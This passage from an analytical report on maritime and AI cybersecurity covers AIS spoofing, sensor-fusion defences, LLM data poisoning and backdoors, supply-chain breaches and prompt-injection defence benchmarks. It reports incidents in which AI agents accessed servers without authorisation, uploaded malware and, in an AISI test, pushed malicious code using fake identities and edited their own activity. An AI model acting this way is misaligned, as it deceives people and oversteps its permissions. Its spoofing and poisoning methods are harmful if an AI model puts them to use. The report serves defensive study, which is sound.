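An attacker can also invent another vessel without falsifying the ship's own position. *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026) explains that AIS messages are open radio broadcasts with no authentication, so anyone within range who has the right equipment can send one under any identity. Large ships update their positions every two to ten seconds while moving, so a receiver normally receives a steady stream of messages from each one.

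Some ships also falsify their own broadcasts. Raymaker and colleagues describe the sanctioned tanker *Hyperion*, whose reported positions moved inland near Vladivostok while those of other ships on the route stayed normal. The false positions were probably meant to deceive distant observers who track oil shipments, but software on a nearby ship receives the same messages.

To see how a false message can become a manoeuvre, suppose the fictional feeder ship is sailing north at 15 knots. An AIS message reports another ship 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, moving west at 12 knots. The other ship's relative position is **r** = (3, 4). Its relative velocity is its own velocity minus the feeder ship's:

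**v** = (−12, 0) − (0, 15) = (−12, −15)

The formula for closest approach, introduced earlier, gives a time of

t = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**) = 96/369 ≈ 0.26 hours, or 15.6 minutes

and a distance of

d = |**r** + **v**t| ≈ |(−0.12, 0.10)| ≈ 0.16 nautical miles, or about 290 metres.

The software therefore predicts a near miss. The other ship appears to be crossing from the right, so the collision regulations require the feeder ship to give way. An immediate turn of 30 degrees to starboard looks like a good solution because it would raise the predicted passing distance to about 1.7 miles. If the feeder ship makes the turn, it will be 1.5 miles east of its planned track when the false ship appears to pass 12 minutes later. This would lose only a little time in open water, but the ship may run aground if there is a sandbank beside its track.

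No public test found so far measures how a ship's collision-avoidance software manoeuvres in response to false AIS messages. The nearest evidence is a drone experiment described in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025). The drone's navigation system, which had learned to avoid obstacles by trial and error, guided it accurately to its target under normal conditions, but false GPS signals led to a collision. The experiment did not restrict the false inputs, so it shows what a very capable attacker might achieve rather than how often an attack would work.

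Attackers can also make AIS less useful without faking a convincing ship. *Towards a Unified Cybersecurity Testing Lab for Satellite, Aerospace, Avionics, Maritime, Drone* (2023) reports 11 kinds of tests, including false collision and man-overboard alerts, on 19 AIS setups. About 89% of the setups were vulnerable to denial of service, an attack that stops equipment from working normally.

### The missing radar echo

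Radar can expose the false ship in the example. The AIS message places it five nautical miles away, where a cargo ship would normally return a clear echo. If the radar shows empty water there, at least one of the two sources is wrong.

The software can't simply delete every AIS contact that lacks a radar echo, because heavy rain, waves or the ship's own structure can hide a real vessel from the radar. If there is enough room behind the ship, slowing down and pointing a camera at the reported position may be safer than ignoring the contact or making a large turn.

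Radar can also reveal an error in the ship's own position. It measures distance and bearing directly from the ship, whereas the software locates an AIS contact by comparing the contact's reported position with the ship's own. If spoofing moves the feeder ship's calculated position one mile east but leaves other ships unaffected, every AIS contact will appear one mile west of its radar echo.

That test fails if the same false signals shift every ship's reported position by the same amount. The errors cancel when the software compares positions, so AIS and radar agree about the other vessels. The feeder ship could still avoid colliding with them, but every ship in the area would be a mile from where its chart showed it. To avoid shallow water, the software would have to compare radar images of the coast, or measured depths, with the chart.

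Attackers can reach radar data too. *Maritime Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of published research, describes a demonstration in which false echoes in a specific pattern carried a command to a ship's radar. It also covers a simulator for attacks on the network that carries radar data. The attackers on *VL Prosperity* apparently entered that ship's network. An intruder who could alter both AIS and radar data on board could supply the missing echo.

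### When fusion helps and when it fails

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. How much it helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose radar and AIS each independently miss a real ship 5% of the time.

| Rule for accepting a contact | Real ships missed | Effect of one false AIS message |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) | The ship may manoeuvre |
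| Both sensors must agree | 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) | None, unless radar also shows something there |

The stricter rule resists the false message but misses 39 times as many real ships. It would also ignore every fishing boat that carries no AIS. Neither rule is safe on its own, so a developer may prefer to give each contact a score that rises or falls with the evidence.

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, built such a system at the University of Plymouth. One image-recognition model examines the camera picture, another the radar display and a third the AIS display. Three checks then adjust the confidence in each contact:

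1. Do the other sensors detect something where they should?
2. Do the positions match after the software converts between the radar map and the camera view?
3. Does the size of the radar echo fit the ship's dimensions according to AIS?

The last check addresses a weakness the team found in simpler fusion. A well-placed false AIS message, combined with the real radar echo and camera image of a buoy, could make the system accept a ship that wasn't there. The check can expose the false ship because a tanker and a buoy should produce radar echoes of very different sizes.

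The final confidence is

C = min(max(C₀ + Σ δₖsₖ, 0), 1)

where C₀ is the model's original confidence, δₖ is the weight of check k, and sₖ is +1 if the contact passes and −1 if it fails. The outer functions keep the result between 0 and 1.

An attacker who satisfies most of the formula's checks can make a false contact more believable than it would have been with no checks at all. For example, if each check has a weight of 0.3, a false contact that starts with a score of 0.7, passes two checks and fails one ends with a score of 1.

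Walter and colleagues tested the system on data that *Bauza*, a crewless research vessel, recorded near Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. They attacked it with false AIS and radar contacts and with two kinds of adversarial image, designed to make a recognition model fail. One kind alters pixels across the picture, while the other adds a visible patch that someone could also print. The table gives the average confidence in objects that didn't exist, so zero is best.

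| Attack | Without fusion checks | With fusion checks | Best conventional defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (image compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (training with patches) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | None tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | None tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | None tested |

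The checks rejected every patch and every false contact that appeared alone. A patch fooled only the camera, so radar and AIS data did not confirm what the camera detected. The paper's abstract therefore reports improvements of "up to" 100%, but with three or five false contacts the improvement was small and the system still had considerable confidence in them, possibly because false AIS and radar contacts confirmed each other. If so, a shipping line that tested its system with one false ship at a time would learn little about an attack that used several.

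Image compression worked better than fusion against altered pixels, but its results varied more. Walter and colleagues warn that compression can also erase small, distant objects, which are often the boats and buoys a ship most needs to see.

The checks didn't harm performance in the 300 scenes without an attack. The average error in confidence about real contacts fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Contacts with little supporting evidence will benefit less, so a lone fishing boat without AIS may be harder to recognise than a ship in busy traffic.

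These results concern scores on an operator's screen, from a system that didn't steer the vessel. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) describe tests closer to steering. They put a copy of *Bauza*'s AI software on a smaller craft, *Yellow Tin*, so they could attack its collision model on the water with less risk of damage. Across the project they found weaknesses ranging from corrupted training data to adversarial patches, but these findings don't show how often an attack would cause a collision.

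### Real boats in disguise

Fusion can also fail when every sensor is working correctly. If a boat carrying explosives looks like a fishing boat, the radar and camera both correctly detect a boat, but the camera software classifies it as harmless.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied this problem for a port with cameras ashore. It evaluated both patches on a hull and physical disguise. Documented attack boats in the Red Sea have included fishing boats, and some have carried dummies that made them look crewed.

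The patches existed only in digital images. They hid the boat in 18% to 29% of attempts when the attacker knew the recognition model or a closely related one, and in 5% to 8% against a different type of model. None of 420 attempts made the software call a hostile boat harmless. But each detector's results come from only 33 to 37 images, so they don't rule out such an attack. A boat that disappears from the camera but remains on radar is fairly easy to flag, because the mismatch can trigger an alarm.

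Disguise creates no such mismatch, so Reifschneider compared the boat's apparent type with how it moved. One check looked at its speed. The other looked at its closing rate, the speed at which its distance from the protected place shrinks:

c = −(**r**·**v**)/|**r**|

A boat heading straight for a stationary target closes at its full speed. If it heads at an angle θ to the direct line, its closing rate is its speed times cos θ. For boats that looked like pleasure craft, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate.

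No public tracks of real attacks were available, so Reifschneider combined recorded AIS tracks of harmless boats with simulated final approaches. The table shows the share of simulated attacks flagged when the boat began its final approach within 4 nautical miles.

| Simulated approach | Speed check | Closing-rate check | Either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at 20 knots | 12% | 95% | 94% |
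| 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| 30 knots, 70 degrees off the direct line | 99% | 27% | 99% |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off, then a direct turn at 1 mile | 12% | 93% | 92% |

(The combined figure in the first row is slightly lower than the closing-rate figure because it includes one more simulated attack.)

The second approach evades most checks because its closing rate is only 20 × cos 60° = 10 knots, just below the limit. At 30 knots and 70 degrees, the closing rate is similar, but the boat exceeds the speed limit. An attacker can stay below both limits only by taking longer. Starting 6 miles out, the boat must cover 5.7 miles to reach the simulation's end point at 0.3 miles, which takes at least 31 minutes at a closing rate of 10.9 knots.

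A high detection rate doesn't guarantee a useful warning. In the last row, the checks flagged 92% of the boats, but the median warning was half a minute because the alarm usually came after the final turn.

False alarms would also be a problem. The two checks together flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. A port with 100 pleasure craft approaching on a summer day could expect about 12 false alarms if its traffic resembled the test data. Guards who receive that many may stop taking them seriously.

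The simulations used AIS tracks in place of radar, and Reifschneider assumed that the software always matched a radar track to the correct boat in the camera image. In a crowded harbour, the software could confuse two boats. The simulations also protected only stationary places, such as berths and anchored ships. A feeder ship under way would need different limits, because at 15 knots its closing speed on even an anchored yacht dead ahead would exceed the 10.9-knot limit.

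## How do suppliers expose a fleet?

A supplier's software is already on board a ship, whereas forged notices and false satellite signals come from outside. The shipping line installed the software and often lets the supplier change it later. The fictional line depends on two supply chains, one for the parts of its AI systems and one for equipment and services that conventional ships also need.

| Supply chain | What it delivers | What could happen after a compromise |
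|---|---|---|
| AI | Training data | A model learns a hidden or mistaken response |
| AI | Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The line installs a model that someone has altered |
| AI | Software packages | Hostile code runs on every computer that installs them |
| AI | Tools for agents | The agent receives false results, or an outsider uses its permissions |
| AI | Hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers | An outsider reads requests, changes answers or stops the service |
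| Ship | Satellite links | Ships and shore lose contact, or an intruder gets into the ship's network |
| Ship | Navigation equipment and charts | Many ships work with the same wrong position or depth |
| Ship | Remote maintenance | An outsider changes engine or steering settings |
| Ship | Updates | Every ship that accepts the update receives altered software |

An update to the collision-avoidance software involves both chains. The developer trains a new detection model on images from several sources and combines it with open-source packages. The satellite provider delivers the update to the ships, where a maintenance account installs it. If a feeder ship then fails to detect a fishing boat, investigators have to consider all of these suppliers.

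Ships also send data back to the developer, which may train its next model on their camera images and AIS messages. Some AIS records from the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz contain false positions, so a model could learn from spoofed tracks months after the interference ended, even though nobody meant to attack the model.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model learns something its developer didn't intend. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

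Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document paired a trigger with gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

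They measured success with perplexity, which is high when a text looks unlikely to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

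Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length as the 250 that worked. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the tokens, so a larger training set offers less protection than developers had hoped.

But the implanted behaviour was very limited. If the fictional line's office agent wrote gibberish, planners would notice and plan the routes themselves. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Neither experiment taught a model to carry out a hidden plan, such as sending ships on slightly worse routes. The study also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training data, so it doesn't show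 how many would get past a developer's filters.

A third experiment is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes an existing model, adapting it to the company's own work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, so that it refused harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. A shipping line might fine-tune a model on a few thousand old voyage plans, all prepared by one contractor. That contractor would have a better chance of adding 250 bad examples than a stranger who publishes web pages and hopes a developer collects them.

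These numbers apply to language models. The study provides no evidence that 250 poisoned images would mislead a model trained to recognise boats. Walter and colleagues list corrupted training data among the weaknesses they found in the *Bauza* project, but they give no comparable count.

### Altered weights

An attacker can also offer a finished model that already contains a backdoor, instead of tampering with the training data. Open models make this easier, because anyone can download the weights, train them a little more and publish the result under a similar name. The buyer can't find the change by reading the weights, as they might by reading a program's code, because the weights are billions of numbers.

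Ordinary tests may miss the backdoor too. If the trigger occurs in one of every million normal inputs, a shipping line that tests 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. In the fine-tuning experiment, the models also mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so testing a similar phrase usually wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

A shipping line that uses a hosted model never receives the weights, so it avoids the risk of downloading an altered copy. However, it has to trust the supplier's security and may not know when the supplier changes the model.

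### Packages and tools

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets one program use language models from many companies. In March 2026 attackers published altered versions that collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Tom's Hardware linked the breach to a second one at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI companies, and then to unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. It also reported an allegation that fake security credentials from Delve, one of LiteLLM's suppliers, had played a part.

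The last step was different because outsiders used information from the Mercor breach to help them reach the model. The malicious package didn't spread from company to company by itself. Still, a weakness in a free package helped strangers use one of the most closely guarded models. The fictional line may have LiteLLM inside its fleet agent without ever having heard of it, because a software vendor chose the package.

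The public registries where developers get packages and models are an obvious target. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had gained unauthorized access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Anyone who altered a popular model there could reach everyone who downloaded it, although accessing a server does not by itself alter its models.

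Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found similar incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded malware it had made for a test to a public download platform. GovTech reports that 15 systems downloaded the file in the hour or so it was there, including one at a cybersecurity company that routinely analyses such files. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in another company's test environment left a connection open. Anthropic had also run the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. A supplier's configuration error thus contributed to the incidents even at a company that specialises in AI.

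Tools for agents carry a further risk because a model chooses between them by reading their descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A hostile developer could describe a weather tool as the most accurate source for every voyage and then have it return false forecasts. The tool's output can also contain a prompt injection, as an email can.

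An attacker can also use a compromised tool to move from one agent to another. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, the attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-service agent, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. On the fictional line, an attacker could similarly use a compromised tug-booking tool to reach fuel payments.

### A model that tried to get malicious code accepted

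An AI model can also attack a supply chain. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

The agent looked up the project's maintainers and submitted a code change. It then created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to place hidden instructions where other AI coding tools might follow them.

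AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

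The same behaviour also appeared in some runs with correct instructions, so a faulty task doesn't fully explain it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it described the margin as narrow in several cases because avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a belief that everything was simulated can't fully excuse its behaviour. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

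For a shipping line, the open-source project matters more than the model's motives. Ship software can contain packages maintained by one or two volunteers, and an agent can keep writing to those volunteers under many names. This maintainer refused the code, but a tired one might have accepted it, and the shipping line would have received it months later in a routine update.

### Into Anthropic through its business software

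In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The researchers were working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws, and they got in through other companies' software for administration and sales. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither the vendors nor the flaws have been named.

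| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Salary and job-offer details | Customers' messages to Claude |
| Meeting transcripts | Claude's answers |
| Internal chats, some about advanced models | Source code |
| Some business contacts and basic account records | Model weights |

The fullest account of Anthropic's reply is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Washington Post*'s story. Anthropic said Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the business tools. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

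The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral presents it in its draft report as a warning for American companies. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral is already valued at $1.4 billion. The company sells AI security tools, so it benefits from a dramatic result. But Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and considered the problem significant. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better.

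If the fictional line were a customer, the intruders might have learned which of its planners used Claude and how to contact them. That would help someone write a convincing phishing email. The intruders wouldn't have seen the charter terms in the planners' requests, and they couldn't have altered the model behind the office agent.

### The satellite provider

Satellite companies manage the terminals on their customers' ships from shore, so they don't have to visit a ship to change a setting. An intruder with the same access can send a command to the whole fleet.

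On 18 March 2025 the hacking group Lab Dookhtegan announced that it had cut the communications of 116 Iranian ships. The group said crews could no longer communicate with one another or with ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Hackers Claim to Have Disabled Iranian Ship Communications*. *Hacker Group claims to have eliminated communications on 116 Iranian vessels* lists 50 ships of the National Iranian Tanker Company and 66 of the cargo line IRISL. Nobody has independently confirmed the group's figure.

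There is better evidence for a second attack in August 2025. The group told Iran International that it had hit 39 tankers and 25 cargo ships of the same two companies by breaking into Fanava, an Iranian supplier of their satellite communications (*Hackers disrupt communications of dozens of Iranian oil and cargo ships*, 2025). Paganini (2025), in *Lab Dookhtegan hacking group disrupts communications on dozens of Iranian ships*, describes screenshots that showed root access (full administrative control) on satellite terminals. The attackers also reportedly wiped essential data.

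Screenshots can support the claim that the group got into the terminals, but not the claim that 64 ships lost contact. The Maritime Executive noted that neither shipping company acknowledged any effect on its operations. However, companies under US sanctions may have had reasons to stay silent.

The claim that the March attack used a single point of entry is an inference. Cydome, which analysed the attack, noted that commands had apparently reached 116 ships at the same time, which suggests a high degree of automation. It also warned that an intruder in a ship's communication device might move into its IT and OT systems. No account shows that this happened on the Iranian ships, so the two attacks are evidence that ships lost communications, but not that they lost steering.

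Recovery from a wiped terminal is slow because the wipe also cuts the link the provider would use to repair it. In March the group said full restoration could take weeks. If technicians visited four ships a day, they would need 29 days to reach 116 ships. Meanwhile, the crews on board could still navigate and run the engines. On the fictional line, the same attack would cut all 20 ships off from the remote operations centre at once.

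### Remote maintenance and updates

An engine maker that can read temperatures and pressures from ashore may spot a worn part before it fails. If its account can also change settings, whoever steals the password can change them too. A buyer therefore needs to know whether each supplier can only read data or also send commands, and whether one account gives access to one ship or the whole fleet. A connection that the crew opens for an hour gives an intruder far less time than one that is always on.

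Companies will find it hard to do without remote access to their ships' engines. In Norway, three cargo ships share one engineer ashore. Closing the connection would protect the engines from an intruder, but it would also leave the engineer unable to help.

A supplier's software update can carry malware into a shipping company. In June 2017, attackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. They did not have to target the Danish carrier Maersk to infect it, because one of its offices used the software. Maersk's office and terminal computers failed, but its ships could still sail. The company estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

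In January 2023 a ransomware attack forced DNV to shut down the servers for ShipManager, its fleet-management software. DNV reported that about 70 customers with around 1,000 ships were affected, but the software on board continued to work offline. A ship that needs its supplier's servers to navigate could not do so during a similar shutdown.

A digital signature can prove that an update came from the supplier, but it won't reveal malicious code added before the supplier signed it. Refusing updates doesn't solve this, because known flaws would go unfixed.

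### Cranes, buses and cars

Governments worry that a foreign manufacturer could deliberately misuse its maintenance access, or that its own government could force it to. The best-known disputes concern Chinese equipment on land. In each, the evidence that the manufacturer can access the machines is much stronger than the evidence that it has abused this access.

The Chinese company ZPMC built about 80% of the cranes that load and unload container ships at US ports. In September 2024, investigators from two US House committees reported that some of its cranes contained cellular modems not included in the ports' contracts, and that ZPMC had asked ports for remote access. Earlier that year, the Coast Guard had said that the cranes' design may let people control, service and program them remotely. ZPMC replied that its cranes pose no cybersecurity risk, and the American Association of Port Authorities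 said it knew of no security breach caused by one. A modem is a possible way in for an attacker, but it can also serve ordinary maintenance, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone intended to misuse it. An undocumented modem is still a problem because a port can't monitor a connection it doesn't know about.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority in Oslo, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong inside a mine, where outside signals couldn't interfere. It found that Yutong could remotely access the control system for the battery and power supply to install updates and diagnose faults. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but couldn't drive it remotely. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus. Yutong said that it complies with local laws, stores vehicle data encrypted in Frankfurt and uses it only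 to maintain and improve its vehicles.

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule banning certain communication and automated-driving systems with links to China or Russia from connected cars. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The department based the rule on risks such as data theft and remote manipulation, and didn't need to show that a manufacturer had already done either. China's government accused the United States of stretching national security too far. The rule covers passenger cars, so shipping lines can't use it as a list of forbidden ship equipment.

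A ship's engine or navigation system can have the same kind of manufacturer connection as the Oslo bus. Buying from a friendly country lowers the risk that a hostile government will order the manufacturer to use that connection, but it does little to stop a thief who has the manufacturer's password. The Iranian shipping companies reportedly lost their links through a supplier from their own country.

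Ruter also tested an older bus, made by the Dutch manufacturer VDL, that couldn't receive software updates remotely. Nobody could use an update to disable it remotely, but a technician had to visit the bus to correct a flaw. Needing a technician on site is a much bigger problem for a ship in the middle of an ocean than for a bus at a depot in Oslo.

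## Which technical defences limit what a compromised AI can do?

An email, a sign or a false position will sometimes deceive the AI on the fictional shipping line, however well its developers train it. A sensible design therefore limits the damage a deceived AI can do. The main tool is ordinary software outside the model that can block the model's requests. This software applies the same rules whether or not an attacker has deceived the model.

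### A permission table for the fleet agent

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. The office agent proposes routes and speeds, so it needs to read a lot of data but change very little. Syed and colleagues suggest stricter safeguards where harm is harder to undo, so payments and orders to ships would need much stricter safeguards than drafts. The table shows one way to apply this.

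| Action | May the agent do it? | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read email, forecasts and charter orders | Yes | Software labels all outside text as unverified |
| Save notes for later voyages | Yes, for 14 days | Each note keeps its source and its label |
| Propose a route | Draft only | A route checker tests depth, exclusion zones and speed |
| Change a voyage record | No | A planner makes the change |
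| Send a route to a ship | No | A separate service sends only routes that a planner has signed |
| Write to outsiders | Draft only | A planner sends the message |
| Pay suppliers | No | Finance staff pay from their own system |
| Change charts, safety limits or its own permissions | No | Two engineers must agree |
| Edit or delete logs | No | A separate server stores them |
| Connect to a ship's network | No | The agent has no account there |

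The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several measures that support such a table. Agents that read should be separate from agents that act, and software should check permissions at every request. Designers or operators should decide which steps need human approval, because an agent that makes this decision itself can be manipulated into skipping the approval request.

Suppose the false port notice now deceives the agent completely.

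1. **Draft.** The agent proposes a route to the false waiting area. It can't change the voyage record or contact the ship.
2. **Rule-based check.** The route checker compares the draft with official charts that the agent can't edit. For every leg it requires

   charted depth + tide − draught − squat ≥ 1 metre

   where draught is how deep the ship sits in the water and squat is how much deeper it sinks when moving. With a draught of 7.6 metres, a squat of 0.5 and a tide of 0.8, a charted depth of 8 metres leaves only 0.7 metres, and the checker rejects the route. It also rejects routes through exclusion zones and speeds above the limit.
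3. **Approval.** The planner sees that the new waiting area comes from an unverified email. Company rules require a call to the port on a number already on file.
4. **Signature.** If the planner approves, software signs the route with the planner's private key. The signature covers the ship's name, every waypoint, a serial number and an expiry time, so nobody can alter the route afterwards or send an old one again.
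5. **Acceptance on board.** A gateway on the ship verifies the signature with the matching public key. iTrust, SUTD also recommends that ships authenticate certain shore commands before carrying them out. The ship repeats the depth check with its own charts and actual draught, and the officer on watch accepts or rejects the route.

If an attacker's email names a deep, permitted anchorage, the route passes all the automatic checks, and the signature proves only that the planner approved it. Only the phone call can then reveal that the email is false. If the planner skips the call, the ship loses time and perhaps its berth, but the checks still prevent the email from sending it across a sandbank.

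### How well do defences against prompt injection work?

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared permissions that other software enforces with defences that ask the model to resist attacks. The study ran two small open models on 13 office and industrial tasks, with 156 attacks per defence on each model. In the table, "marking" means labelling outside text so that the model can recognise it, and a "detector" is a second call to the model to check for attacks.

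| Defence | Smaller model: successful attacks | Smaller model: tasks completed without attack | Larger model: successful attacks | Larger model: tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and marking | 42% | 54% | 40% | 100% |
| Marking and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
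| Strict checks on each tool request | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Permissions limited to the current task | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Task permissions, marking and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

A list of allowed tools did little to stop attacks because an attacker can misuse a permitted tool, for example by changing the recipient of an email. Task permissions, which also restrict what each tool may be used on, stopped most attacks, even though the larger model still attempted the attacker's action in 84% of cases. The smaller model completed more work with task permissions than without, because they also blocked unauthorised actions it attempted by mistake.

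All successful attacks against task permissions were on one task, where the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker made it write a false one. Every attack on that task worked with the larger model. The false port notice exploits the same gap.

The detector appears to do even better on the larger model, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attackers got past 12 recent defences. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

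*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much an attacker's ability to adapt matters with newer models. Its automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 browser tasks and revised its text after each failure.

| Agent | Original attack | After adaptation | Adapted: false answer | Adapted: changed data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
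| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

A company that tested GPT-5.5 only with the original attacks would have seen about one attack succeed in 200 tasks. The last two columns matter for the permission table because taking away the agent's right to change records addresses only the last one. A planner can still receive a false answer, which was the easier goal against all four agents.

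Permissions enforced outside the model have so far held up better against adapted attacks, though the evidence is much thinner. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls with programmable rules. The standard attack succeeded in 4.2% of cases and an adapted one in 2.6%. The researchers tried only one adapted attack, which they wrote by hand, so a persistent attacker might do better.

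Progent can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on tasks where the agent has to act on outside information, as a fleet agent does. Progent blocked nearly all attempts to make the agent use the wrong tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks even when it wasn't under attack. Progent also gave little protection when false information led the agent to make a wrong decision using a permitted tool. Task Shield, which asks another model to judge each step, roughly tripled the running time. CaMeL plans the work before the agent reads any outside text. Aljumaily and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks on a common benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

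These figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the products. They suggest that a shipping line should measure how much useful work a defence prevents as well as how many attacks it blocks. Tripling the running time hardly matters for a route that a planner will check in an hour, but a planner who has to redo 70% of the agent's work will soon ask for the restrictions to be removed.

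Software should also limit how many requests an agent can submit for human approval. If a planner overlooks one harmful request in ten and an attacker can make the agent submit 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If software blocks the agent after two requests, the chance falls to 19%. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues with a fully compromised model and no permission checks, a severe action always got past the reviewer eventually. With a limit of one request, this happened 17% of the time, and ordinary work fell by about four percentage points. The simulated reviewer's error rate was an assumption, so these results support having a limit but don't show where a company should set it.

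### Keeping AI away from the controls

Limiting an AI agent's permissions does not stop an intruder who reaches the engine controls another way. In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure in general. It sorts AI uses by the levels of the Purdue model, a common way to divide industrial networks. This report added the examples from the fictional ships.

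| Network level | AI use in the guidance | Example on the fictional line |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors and actuators | Supply data for training and for finding deviations | Temperature sensors on the engine |
| 1: local controllers | Small, pre-trained models detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state | The engine controller recognises unusual vibration |
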